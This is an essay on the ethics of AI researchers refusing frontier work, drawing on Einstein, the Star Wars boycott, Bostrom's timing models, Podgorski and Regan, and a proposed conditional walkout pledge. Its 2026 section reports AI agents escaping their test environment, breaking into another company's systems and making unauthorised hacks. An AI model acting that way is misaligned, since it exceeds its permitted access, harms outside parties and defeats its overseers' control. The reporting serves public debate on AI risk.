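We can sort protective goods by whether people would still want them if no one else had them or was building them. A village wants a levee whatever other villages do, because the river will rise anyway. A country wants an army mainly because other countries have them. If the others disbanded theirs and raised no more, it would have no invader to repel.

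Levees and armies are both defensive goods, but villages would all flood if none of them built levees, while a world in which no country raised an army would have no invasions.

Whether frontier AI is a shared defence has to be judged from the position of the people who need protection. A burglar would want the only gun in town, and a government might want the only army in the world, but neither desire is evidence that the public needs defending.

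Frontier AI passes the test as protection against disease, since cancer and malaria kill people whether or not anybody is building AI. But it fails as protection against other people's frontier AI, because there would be none to defend against if everyone refused to build it.

If all capabilities work stopped tomorrow, criminals could still misuse existing models. But those models would not improve, and defenders could use equally strong ones. Using an existing model to fix insecure software is not capabilities work, so researchers who refuse capabilities work have no reason to object to it.

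A thing can pass the test and still be too dangerous to make. A drug that cured arthritis but had a fair chance of starting a plague would pass, since people with arthritis want relief whatever anyone else is making. The test only identifies needs that builders create for one another, so the danger has to be judged separately.

### Einstein and the Belgian army

Albert Einstein changed his mind about refusing military service when the threat changed. According to *Albert Einstein*, a profile on The Men Who Said No, a website about war resisters, he declared in 1929 that he would refuse all war service, whatever he thought of the war's causes. In a speech in New York at the end of 1930, he said that conscripts should refuse to serve and that pacifists in countries without conscription should declare publicly that they would never take up arms. If even 2 per cent did so, he argued, governments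 would be powerless because they would not dare to imprison so many.

Young Americans began to wear badges marked "2%", but the speech also drew criticism. JTA's *Seek to Ban Einstein on Coast for Pacifist Speech* reported a suggestion at an American Legion meeting in Los Angeles that Einstein be barred from visiting California. The New York Herald-Tribune described the speech as "baying at the moon".

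Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933. Einstein, who spent part of that year in Belgium, told its king that the Belgian army was now a means of defence and that conscientious objectors should have alternative service. He also said that if he were Belgian, he would not refuse to serve. Pacifists were horrified, and he replied that he loathed all armies but that "these hateful weapons offer the only effective protection".

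Einstein denied that he had renounced his earlier opinions and said he still hoped for a time when refusal would serve human progress. In *Relativity and Pacifism*, an article for an American Trotskyist newspaper, Stamm (1933) mocked him for postponing his principle while advocating its opposite.

Stamm had a point about the 1929 declaration, which allowed no exceptions. The 1930 plan is easier to defend, because it assumed that governments would hesitate to fill their prisons and that refusal would spread to every country that might fight. Neither assumption held for Nazi Germany. Refusal in Belgium alone would have disarmed Belgium while Germany stayed armed.

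Belgium would not have wanted its army if Germany had had none, so its army fails the test. But Belgium did need an army, because Germany had one. People may still need a defence that fails the test, but how much they need it depends on what others are doing.

A defender of careful labs can fairly compare his position to Einstein's in 1933, since he would like everyone to stop but thinks it would be foolish to stop alone. However, a Belgian recruit did not strengthen the German army, whereas a researcher at a careful lab may well strengthen its rivals, who can copy its methods, hire its staff or hurry to match its latest model. The Belgian army was also unlikely to destroy the country it defended. Germany overran that country in less than three weeks in 1940, but this does not make Belgium's preparations foolish.

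### The scientists who refused Star Wars

The dispute about American missile defence in the 1980s was closer to the present one, because the two sides disagreed about whether the programme was a defence at all. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked the scientists who had given America nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete", as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* records. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, was a programme to develop ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight.

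David Wright, a young physicist at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking SDI money. They started circulating a petition among the faculty in mid-June 1985, according to Physics Today. In a version of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous", promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. They also argued that taking part would lend the programme their universities' good name and help it win support in Congress.

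By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, an organiser told the Los Angeles Times in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The Pentagon's SDI office replied that early in 1986 scientists had sent it 3,000 basic research proposals without being asked, and that it could afford to fund only a tenth of them.

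A rival group of about 90 scientists and engineers told a Senate subcommittee that it made good moral sense to develop "a defensive system to protect our people from a nuclear attack". The organisers of the boycott thought SDI would put people in more danger. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, quotes their view that space weapons "would both threaten and invite a first strike" and offer only imaginary protection.

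A missile shield could make an attack more likely. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a shield that can stop 200. If the other side fires all of its missiles, 800 get through, so the shield is almost no use against a surprise attack. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 800 missiles on the ground, it can stop the 200 that remain. The other side can work this out, and it may build more missiles or decide to fire before it loses them. Both sides could end up in more danger, even if every engineer who worked on the shield wanted only to save lives.

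People would want such a shield only because nuclear missiles exist, and the missiles would still have existed if every scientist in the world had refused to work on shields. So the signers could not claim that universal refusal would remove the threat, and had to argue that the shield would fail and would make war more likely. People who refuse frontier AI work have an easier case in this respect, because the same kind of work produces both the protection and most of what it protects against.

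The signers had some support from their profession. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, in which 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. Yet 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence. A physicist could therefore support studying missile defence and oppose deploying it, much as someone today might favour safety research and oppose building stronger models.

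Most of the people who pledged worked at universities, where refusing SDI money meant giving up one possible grant. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories circulated a letter to Congress instead, since for some of them a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. A pretraining researcher at a frontier lab is in the same position as those laboratory scientists. Some people who shared the signers' fears still disliked the campaign. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research.

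### When protectors are a danger

Even a defence that works can harm the people it protects. In an article for OUPblog, the philosopher Ned Dobos compares a country's armed forces to a gun in the home. The owner buys it to stop intruders, but one member of the family may shoot another, a stray bullet may hit a neighbour, and the owner may be too quick to use it. Dobos accepts that some wars are just, as most people accept that shooting an intruder can be, but argues that states should not keep armies ready to fight them.

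Armies often turn on the states they serve. Dobos counts 232 successful military coups in 94 countries since 1950. A neighbour may also attack because it fears an army that was supposed to deter it. Governments that spend heavily on armed forces tend to use them, and will sometimes do so unjustly, even if they sincerely mean to fight only just wars.

Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, replies that soldiers in a just war are often fulfilling a duty to protect others, and that a country must prepare if it can foresee such a duty. She imagines someone who cannot save a drowning child because he never learned to swim. He has no duty to attempt the rescue, but he was wrong not to learn if he could easily have done so and had good reason to expect the emergency. She concludes that people who would abolish armies must explain why we should leave ourselves unable to help.

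Fabre limits this duty: we need not prepare if doing so would burden us excessively, and we must not if it would burden others more than they can reasonably be expected to bear. She also accepts much of what Dobos says. A country prone to coups has a strong reason to do without an army, whereas a stable democracy can usually keep its generals in check. She concedes that if having an army were as likely to harm some people wrongly as not having one was to leave others unprotected, we should abolish it, because harming people is worse than failing to protect them. She defends armies partly because they may protect far more people than they endanger.

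Defenders of careful labs can use Fabre's swimmer to argue that, if rivals will soon have dangerous AI, careful people should learn to build and control it before the emergency arrives. But the limits Fabre sets count against them. Democracies have had generations to learn how to control their generals, while no one yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Defenders also cannot say that the labs endanger a few people to protect many, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everybody. Fabre suggests that when the people at risk overlap with those who need protection, we should perhaps be guided by what they would consent to. For frontier AI the two groups are the same, so she would presumably want to know whether the labs lower the total risk those people face, and whether those people would consent to the labs' work.

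### Defence against rivals

On the day Coxon resigned, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued for frontier AI as a national defence. He said America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). An official in Beijing could say the same about the Americans. Each country's AI would then be like an army that it wants mainly because the other has one.

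Anthropic makes a version of this argument about companies. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make it less safe.

Carlsmith goes further than either. He thinks only the prospect of somebody else building superintelligence could now justify building it. He believes even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. If he is right, building superintelligence currently fails the test, because nobody would have good reason to want it yet if nobody else were building it.

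Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to achieve anything like its full potential, so he does not oppose building it for ever. He also warns that people can misuse the argument about rivals, for instance when they mainly want to be part of the action. But he does not think this means Anthropic should shut down alone. Some competitors have said things that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did, as Germany would have done whatever Belgium did.

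This is a respectable argument against stopping alone, but it provides no objection to universal refusal.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the objection that Carlsmith gives up. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure disease and reverse ageing. On this view, frontier AI easily passes the test, because people would want the cures even if no one else were working on them.

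His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it, and 1,400 with it, which is roughly what they could expect if they always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

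This is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

People can also delay the launch, and Bostrom's other models calculate how long they should wait. If the risk starts low, launching at once is usually best. If it starts higher, waiting is worthwhile while safety research reduces it, though seldom for more than a few years. The best wait is shorter when research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting reduces the danger so little. In many of the models, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is ready and then pause briefly before releasing it, because researchers can learn most from studying the actual system.

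These models make a short wait look worse than it is, because they give everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year. The actual figure is roughly 1 in 130, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. So if the risk is 10 per cent, waiting a year for more safety research saves more people than it loses if the research cuts the risk to 9 per cent, but not if it cuts it only to 9.5.

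This comparison and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* both leave out people who have not yet been born. Extinction would deprive humanity of its whole future, whereas a delay only postpones part of it, so anyone who cares about future generations has a strong reason to wait longer. Bostrom emphasises that his paper does not by itself support any policy. In the paper's online discussion, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not, all things considered, endorse a standpoint that counts only existing people. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

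Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Some countries might cheat, or move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap forward dangerously when the pause ended. These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, but several depend on some people continuing the work, so they count for less against a truly universal refusal.

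Permanent universal refusal would be terrible if Bostrom's hopes for medicine are sound, because almost everyone now alive would die of something that AI might have prevented. But Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary, and a pause is often optimal in Bostrom's models too, though generally at a later stage. The practical weakness of Bostrom's timing is that it relies on companies to stop when they have a finished system and the most money to make by releasing it.

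### An ordinary technology

Frontier AI might also be much less important than any of these people think. Carlsmith hopes that AI will be more "normal", at least in the near term, though he doubts it. It would then make many people richer, put some out of work and cause accidents, as electricity and the car did, and governments would gradually learn to regulate it.

An ordinary technology passes the test only weakly. People would like a better car even if nobody else were designing one, but they can manage with the one they have. If frontier AI is like this, refusing to work on it needs no more justification than refusing to design cars. Coxon would have given up his shares to avoid a danger that did not exist, though his refusal would not have left anyone undefended.

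### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the environment they were supposed to work in. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The Straits Times also mentions a series of unauthorised hacks by AI tools during tests that summer.

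A break-in at one company is far from a global catastrophe, but it is good evidence about whether developers can control the AI they build, which the defence argument depends on. An AI that harms outsiders may still deter attackers, but its developers should learn to control it before they build a more powerful one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

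Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for the risk of human extinction is weaker evidence. No one can measure such a probability, and other experts would give very different figures. Sceptics may also suspect that such warnings make a company's products sound powerful. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. But Hubinger knows the field well, and telling the public that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence is an unlikely way to promote the company.

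Hubinger also told the public that the risk from current models was "low". People who quote his 10 per cent figure usually leave this out, but it matters a lot for refusal. If most of the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet, people can avoid most of it by declining to build them and still use the models they have.

More encouragingly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help whoever uses it first. If a company restricts its strongest model to people who look after the computers of hospitals, banks and power stations, they can repair the flaws before criminals find them. Some of this protection passes the test, because criminals were breaking into hospital computers long before they had AI. The rest protects against attackers with similar models,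 and nobody would need it if those models did not exist. All of it depends on the company being able to keep the model restricted, which the break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt.

A few days later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. This makes Bostrom's hopes for medicine look less fanciful. But new drugs, unlike proofs, have to go through years of trials. Partly for this reason, Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of human level would not reduce deaths quickly.

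All this makes it harder to believe that frontier AI is an ordinary technology, because ordinary technologies such as cars do not escape testing and break into other companies by themselves. The year's events also made both the danger and the benefits look more real, but they gave much less evidence that one lab's AI protects the public from another's.

### If everyone refused

The same universal refusal would have very different results depending on what frontier AI is.

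| If frontier AI is mainly | Would people want it if no one else were building it? | If everyone refused to build it | What this implies about refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence against rivals' AI | No | The rivals would stop too, so people would lose little or nothing | No objection to refusing |
| A danger to everyone | No | Everyone would be safer | A reason to refuse |
| A cure whose delay costs lives | Yes | People would die of diseases it could have cured | An objection to refusing for ever, but a weaker one to refusing for a time |
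| An ordinary technology | Yes, but not urgently | People would miss some comforts and income | At most a slight objection |

Universal refusal would clearly be a disaster only if it lasted a long time and frontier AI would otherwise save very many lives. Defenders of the labs who want to ask what would happen if everyone refused therefore need Bostrom's argument rather than their more common argument about rivals.

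Frontier AI can be more than one of these things. A single model might help cure a disease, help a criminal rob a bank and bring a dangerous successor closer. A researcher has to judge which effect is largest for the work she would do. Training a model for a narrow medical purpose may offer much of the benefit and little of the danger. Pretraining the world's most capable general model probably contributes more to the danger, though it might eventually contribute more to medicine as well.

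### What should change a fair judge's mind

Someone who thinks frontier AI is a grave danger should become less sure if researchers find a reliable way to control systems much more capable than today's, and outsiders confirm that it works. A few years without a serious incident would be weaker evidence, since the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. More cases of AI systems escaping containment should make them more sure, especially if the developers had taken great care to prevent it.

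Safety tests may reveal less about how dangerous a system is than people hope. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test one time in ten, and a system with a 20 per cent chance fails one time in five. Both would usually pass, so a company would learn little from a single pass about which of the two it had built. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they cannot easily distinguish a fairly dangerous one from one twice as dangerous.

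The case against delay would grow stronger if frontier systems began to save lives that weaker systems and human scientists could not, and weaker if medicine made great progress without such systems. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could be a reason to put off superintelligence for decades, because most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait.

The argument about rivals requires evidence that they are less careful, that they would continue even if the careful labs stopped, and that a careful lab's work does not just help them catch up. The best evidence against it would be an agreement between America and China that both of them kept. Bessent plainly does not expect one. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks that if progress is gradual, governments will be able to see the dangers in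 the systems they already have instead of having to imagine them.

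## What refusal is worth when others keep building

If everyone refused to build frontier AI, nobody would need protection from rivals' AI, but nobody expects that to happen. Anthropic kept training models after Coxon left, and so did its competitors in America and China. So someone who agrees with him about the danger can still doubt that his refusal was worth anything.

### Broad's question

The English philosopher C. D. Broad raised the underlying problem in a 1916 article about false hypotheses in ethics. People often condemn an act by describing what would happen if everybody did it, even though they know not everybody will. Broad asked why anyone should be bound by a supposition we all know is false.

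Sometimes a free rider's excuse rests on a true fact. Suppose a man is crossing a newly sown lawn, and a park keeper tells him that the grass would die if everyone walked on it. The man replies that everyone else is using the path, so the grass will be fine. He is right about the grass, but he has also given the reason he should keep off it, which is that everyone else is going the long way round and he is not.

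A researcher who is thinking of refusing frontier AI work cannot appeal to the fact that others are holding back, because most of her colleagues are not. If she argues that the world would be safe if everyone refused, she has to answer Broad's objection, and so does a critic who argues that universal refusal would be a disaster.

A rule can be excellent if everyone follows it and disastrous if others do not, so falsely supposing that everyone will follow it can also lead to terrible advice. *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (Podgorski 2018) discusses Derek Parfit's example of the rule that nobody should ever use violence. If everyone followed this rule, the world would be peaceful, so a test based only on universal obedience rates it very highly. But some people are violent, and a person who keeps to the rule among them cannot defend herself or protect anyone weaker. Parfit called this the ideal world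 objection.

"Never build frontier AI" may be a rule of this kind. Defenders of careful labs can say that refusers repeat the pacifist's mistake by acting as though nobody were reckless. The comparison works only if a careful lab can stop a reckless one from doing harm, as someone who fights back can stop a killer. If it can't, a refuser may be more like a bystander who stays out of a brawl because he would make it worse, not because he assumes everyone else is peaceful.

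### Refusing unless others build

The obvious repair is to add a condition to the rule. A pacifist could adopt the rule "Use no violence unless someone else is violent first, and then defend yourself and others." If everyone obeyed it, there would be no violence, just as under pure pacifism, and it does much better in the actual world, where some people are violent. The equivalent for AI would be "Refuse to build frontier AI unless others are building it, and then build it carefully." Many people at Anthropic would probably accept that description of their work.

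Parfit saw that the repair allows too much. If everyone obeys the first half of such a rule, the second half never applies, so its content doesn't affect whether the rule passes the test. "Use no violence unless someone else is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can" also passes.

A rule against building frontier AI could add that, if others build it, a researcher should build it carefully, build it as fast as she can, work only on safety, or go on refusing. All four versions produce the same result when nobody builds, so the universalisation test cannot determine which one she should follow when several labs are building.

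Podgorski considers some ways of breaking the tie. We could follow a rule only where all the tied rules agree, but they disagree about our case, so we would get no advice. We could choose the rule closest to conventional morality, as Brad Hooker does when two codes have equal value, but then the answer would depend on whether the conventions are any good, and there are hardly any about pretraining. Or we could choose whichever rule would have the best results in the circumstances, but then we would be judging the act by its consequences and no longer asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

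The conditional rule has another defect when several people follow it at once. Suppose three labs each adopt "Refuse unless others build, and then build carefully", and all three are already building. Each obeys the rule by continuing, because the other two are still building. They would also all obey it if they stopped together. Three sincere labs could therefore race each other for years under this rule, even though each would rather not.

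### Podgorski's landmines

Most rule consequentialists now accept that they should not assume perfect obedience. Hooker imagines that 90 per cent of people accept a code. Others have proposed judging each rule at whatever level of acceptance suits it best, or by its average results across all levels, and Parfit favoured rules that do best at every level. Podgorski argues that none of these changes is enough. In his view, even a realistic imagined world is misleading, because no individual can bring it about.

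He illustrates the point with two deliberately silly devices. A "goodmine" produces everything that makes life worth living when triggered, and a "badmine" destroys the universe. Suppose there is a rule that everyone must do a jumping jack at noon. A goodmine will go off if everyone follows the rule, but a badmine will go off if anyone does a jumping jack while some people are not following it. In fact, many people are not following it. Under a test of universal obedience, you should still jump, even though this will destroy the universe, because the best imaginable world is one where everyone jumps.

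If the goodmine goes off at 90 per cent instead, Hooker's version leads to the same prescription. If it goes off at every level above 80 per cent while the true level is lower, the large benefits at those higher levels dominate the average. A theory could avoid the disaster by letting consequences in the actual world override the rest. But then it would require people to do whatever has the best consequences in their actual circumstances, which is the act consequentialism its supporters wanted to escape.

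Podgorski argues that Hooker's rule about preventing disaster doesn't solve the problem, because the goodmine could be one that goes off only if everyone accepts an unconditional duty to jump. The code with the best results would then have no exception for disasters.

Podgorski argues that milder versions of the magic mines case are common, in reply to the possible objection that no sensible moral theory has to cope with such a case. Universal pacifism is one, because it would bring enormous benefits that vanish when a few people dissent. Universal refusal to build superintelligence might be another. If one company's system could escape human control and harm everybody, 99 per cent refusal might achieve far less than 100 per cent.

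The effect of refusal also depends on who refuses, as well as on what percentage do. Podgorski notes that if 90 per cent of people accept a rule telling the richest tenth to give away half their income, the result depends on whether the dissenters are the rich. Similarly, if 90 per cent of AI researchers refused and the rest were scattered among a dozen firms, progress would probably slow a great deal. If the remaining tenth all worked for one reckless company, that company would have no competitors.

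By Podgorski's argument, neither Coxon's critics nor his admirers can make their case by describing how bad or good a world where nobody builds frontier AI would be, because he could not have brought that world about. Such descriptions can still help us judge institutions, since Podgorski allows us to assess a whole practice by imagining it in force, as long as we do not assume that individuals should act as if it already were. Someone who thinks a worldwide ban on frontier AI would be excellent would still have to ask separately what to do before there is one.

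#### Joining a wrong that will happen anyway

Other people's actions can still matter. Podgorski accepts that a getaway driver has a reason not to join a robbery even if the robbers would manage without him. That reason depends on what people are actually doing, or would actually do with his help, rather than on an imaginary world.

He contrasts this with a case from David Estlund. A patient needs an operation that takes two surgeons, Slice and Patch, but each goes golfing, knowing that the other won't turn up. Podgorski is not sure that Slice acts wrongly by staying away, because operating alone would be futile at best and might harm the patient. He concludes that futility weakens our reasons to contribute to a shared good much more than our reasons to stay out of a shared wrong.

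This helps people who refuse to build frontier AI. If frontier AI is a grave danger that people should not create, a researcher has a reason to stay out of it even if the lab replaces her in a week. By contrast, a critic who wants her to help a careful lab defend the public has to show that her help would do some good. But the driver knows that robbery is wrong, whereas many researchers believe that their lab reduces the danger. The comparison gives them no reason to leave until someone persuades them that they are mistaken.

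### Which researchers count as everyone

A researcher who wants to consider more than her own resignation has to choose a reference class. It could include all AI researchers, only the conscientious ones, or only those who reason as she does.

If every researcher everywhere refused, the race to build frontier AI would end. An individual researcher might wish for that, but people determined to build will not stop because she has.

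If only conscientious researchers refuse to build frontier AI, they would leave it to everyone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider what would happen if only cautious countries stopped. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want a halt that covers every country, with inspectors to check how people use AI chips, and don't conclude that cautious countries should keep building.

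Some invented figures show what a departure by every conscientious researcher would have to achieve to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose again that this risk is about 22.5 per cent as things stand, 30 per cent if the less careful company leads, and 1 per cent if there is a coordinated halt. Suppose also that if all these researchers left, the less careful company would lead unless there was a halt. Their departure would then reduce the overall risk only if it raised the chance of a halt above about 26 per cent.

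That is a lot to expect of any protest, though this one would be extraordinary. The less careful company also employs conscientious people. If losing them slowed it enough to cut the risk under its lead from 30 per cent to 25, the protest would need only a little over a 10 per cent chance of causing a halt. Losing them might also make the company more careless, which would raise the required chance.

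The third reference class is the people who, like the psychological twins, reason so similarly that they will probably make the same decision. For Coxon this group may have been quite small, since most of his colleagues had heard the same arguments and stayed.

Refusal doesn't automatically become more attractive when more people refuse. If one careful person's departure does a little harm, the departure of fifty who think alike may do fifty times as much. The same reasoning applies to people who take jobs at frontier labs because someone worse might otherwise do so. One such person may slightly improve a lab, but hundreds may provide much of the talent that keeps the race going. Anyone who asks refusers to consider the effects of their policy should ask the same of joiners.

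### Cooperating with whoever is willing

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Donald Regan (1980) offered a more systematic way of choosing the group. He began with two ideas that appeal to anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Each person should do whatever has the best results in her circumstances, and any group should together produce the best results open to it. Every member of a group can satisfy the first principle while the group fails to satisfy the second.

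Regan's best-known example has two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, Whiff is right not to push given Poof's choice, since pushing alone would reduce the result from 6 to nothing. The same is true of Poof. Each has done the best he could individually, but the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

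Asking what would happen if everyone pushed doesn't solve the problem, because it leads Whiff to push, which works if Poof pushes too but otherwise leaves them with nothing. Regan wanted a theory that was "adaptable". *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a theory as adaptable if the people who follow it, however many there are, are certain to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proved that no theory of the traditional kind has this property.

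Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each person first to identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. She must then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everybody outside it will behave. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with a very similar idea. Harrod thought that when a good practice is not widely followed, a person should ask whether it would still be worth following if only conscientious people followed it. He answered the complaint that nobody is perfectly moral by saying that people need only be moral enough to act disinterestedly in this kind of case.

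Applied to frontier AI, Regan's theory avoids the pacifist's mistake because it treats people who will build regardless as part of the circumstances. It also drops the assumption, shared by most universalisation tests, that everyone in the group should do the same thing. The best plan for people who fear frontier AI might be for some to resign publicly, some to stay in safety work and others to advise governments. Coxon and Hubinger might each have been doing his part in the same good plan, even though one left Anthropic and the other stayed.

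But they did not agree on such a plan, and this is the practical weakness of the theory. To follow it, a researcher has to find out who else is willing to cooperate. Their willingness may depend on whether they expect her to cooperate, which depends on what she expects of them. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's version as either circular or self-contradictory for reasons of this sort. Regan spent two chapters arguing that it was neither. Even if he succeeded, a researcher at a lab usually cannot tell which of her colleagues would walk out with her.

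### People who will race regardless

In a footnote, Carlsmith applies the idea of correlated decisions to Anthropic. Some people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would gain if all held back but each is tempted to go on. They might say that Anthropic should stop, because it should follow the policy it wants every company to follow.

Carlsmith replies that this reasoning covers only companies whose decisions vary with Anthropic's own, so it leaves out people who will go ahead regardless. He mentions that, under some theories, Anthropic might have to follow the policy these people would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural. He is right to be wary of it, since Anthropic can no more make reckless people wise than it can make everybody a pacifist.

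His argument changes when one researcher is deciding. The people whose decisions matter are then mostly other researchers, some of whom work for the companies that intend to race. A chief executive may be impossible to persuade while a dozen of his best engineers are as worried as Coxon was. If those engineers reason as Coxon did, their decisions can be correlated with his even though their employer's decisions are not correlated with Anthropic's.

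A researcher also risks less by being wrong about the correlation. If Anthropic stopped in the hope that its rivals would stop too, and they did not, it would lose its lead. If a researcher leaves in the same hope and nobody follows, she loses her salary and the company loses one employee, but the race goes on much as before.

One researcher achieves much less than a company, even when others reason as she does. A company can switch off a training run. Twenty researchers in five companies can delay several, but their employers will try to replace them, and the researchers may never learn about each other. Any of them would be wrong to resign on the assumption that such a group must be large.

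Carlsmith does not think reckless competitors justify a careful company in racing forever. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to public advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. Refusing can still be right when others will not join in, but the argument for it must then be either that it would do good without them or that taking part is wrong.

### When each would stop if the others did

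Many researchers may face an assurance problem, in which each person would rather stop building than continue if enough others stop, but nobody wants to stop alone. A purely selfish researcher is in a different position, because she does better by building whether or not the others stop.

Suppose the frontier labs employ 1,000 researchers and will halt if at least 300 refuse to work. A halt would be worth 10 points to each researcher because everyone would be safer. A researcher who refuses would lose 5 points in pay and career prospects. Suppose also that 400 of the researchers would value having done their part in a successful refusal at 8 points. The table shows what each of these 400 can expect.

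| Her choice | At least 300 others refuse | Fewer than 299 others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 13 | −5 |
| Keep working | 10 | 0 |

A researcher should refuse if the chance that the others will bring about a halt without her is greater than 5 in 8. This ignores the unlikely case in which exactly 299 others refuse, where her own refusal would bring about the halt and she would have even more reason to join. Suppose that each of the 400 willing researchers puts the chance at one half. They all keep working and there is no halt, although it needed only 300 of them. None of them has been selfish or foolish, but each may believe that her colleagues do not care.

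A conditional pledge removes the worst outcome in the table. If a researcher promises to stop only when 299 others have promised the same, she never loses 5 by stopping alone. Signing gets her 13 if the pledge takes effect and nothing if it doesn't, while not signing gets her 10 or nothing. So she should sign however pessimistic she is.

That changes if signing can get her into trouble, which makes secrecy very important. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that her name leaks if the pledge fails, and that a leak would do her 5 units of harm. She should then sign only if she thinks the pledge has better than a 1 in 7 chance of succeeding.

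No pledge of this kind would persuade someone who puts no value on doing her part. She gets 5 if she joins a successful refusal and 10 if she lets others carry it out. If frontier AI is a danger, she is the free rider, hoping that 300 other people will sign.

### The pledge proposed in May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on an online forum in May 2026, describes a pledge like this. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life because they could not rule out a catastrophe. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones.

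Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab signed too. The author left both numbers open and suggested counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could keep the promise without resigning, by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or turning up and refusing to do anything except safety work.

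A secure website would check that signers really worked at the labs and would keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish the number of signers at each lab without naming the lab. Signers could then see how close the pledge was to taking effect and plan for it, and the public would learn how many researchers were willing to give something up.

Requiring signatures from every lab answers the worry that conscientious people will stop and hand the lead to the rest, but it also lets the most reluctant lab decide for everyone. The author gives 27, 98 and 125 as examples of signature counts the website might show for three labs. If *N* were 100, two of the labs would fall short, so none of those 250 people would have to stop. Using the same *N* for every lab also ignores their size, since a hundred people might be most of the researchers at one lab and a small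 fraction at another.

The proposal might not work without the labs whose staff will not sign, according to one reader. He estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI. He also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it very little. The author thought that the labs still needed their researchers but agreed that researchers might be losing their chance to make a big difference.

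The author acknowledged several obstacles. Checking a work email address without alerting the employer is hard, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do it. A preliminary survey, to find out what kind of pledge researchers would accept, would probably need approval from an ethics board. Signers could lose their jobs when they stopped work, and those on American H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and penalties worse than dismissal.

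The author also hoped that failure would be useful, because if few people signed, this would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so strengthen the case for governments to regulate the industry. But a short list could equally mean that most researchers think the danger is small, fear deportation, or do not trust the website.

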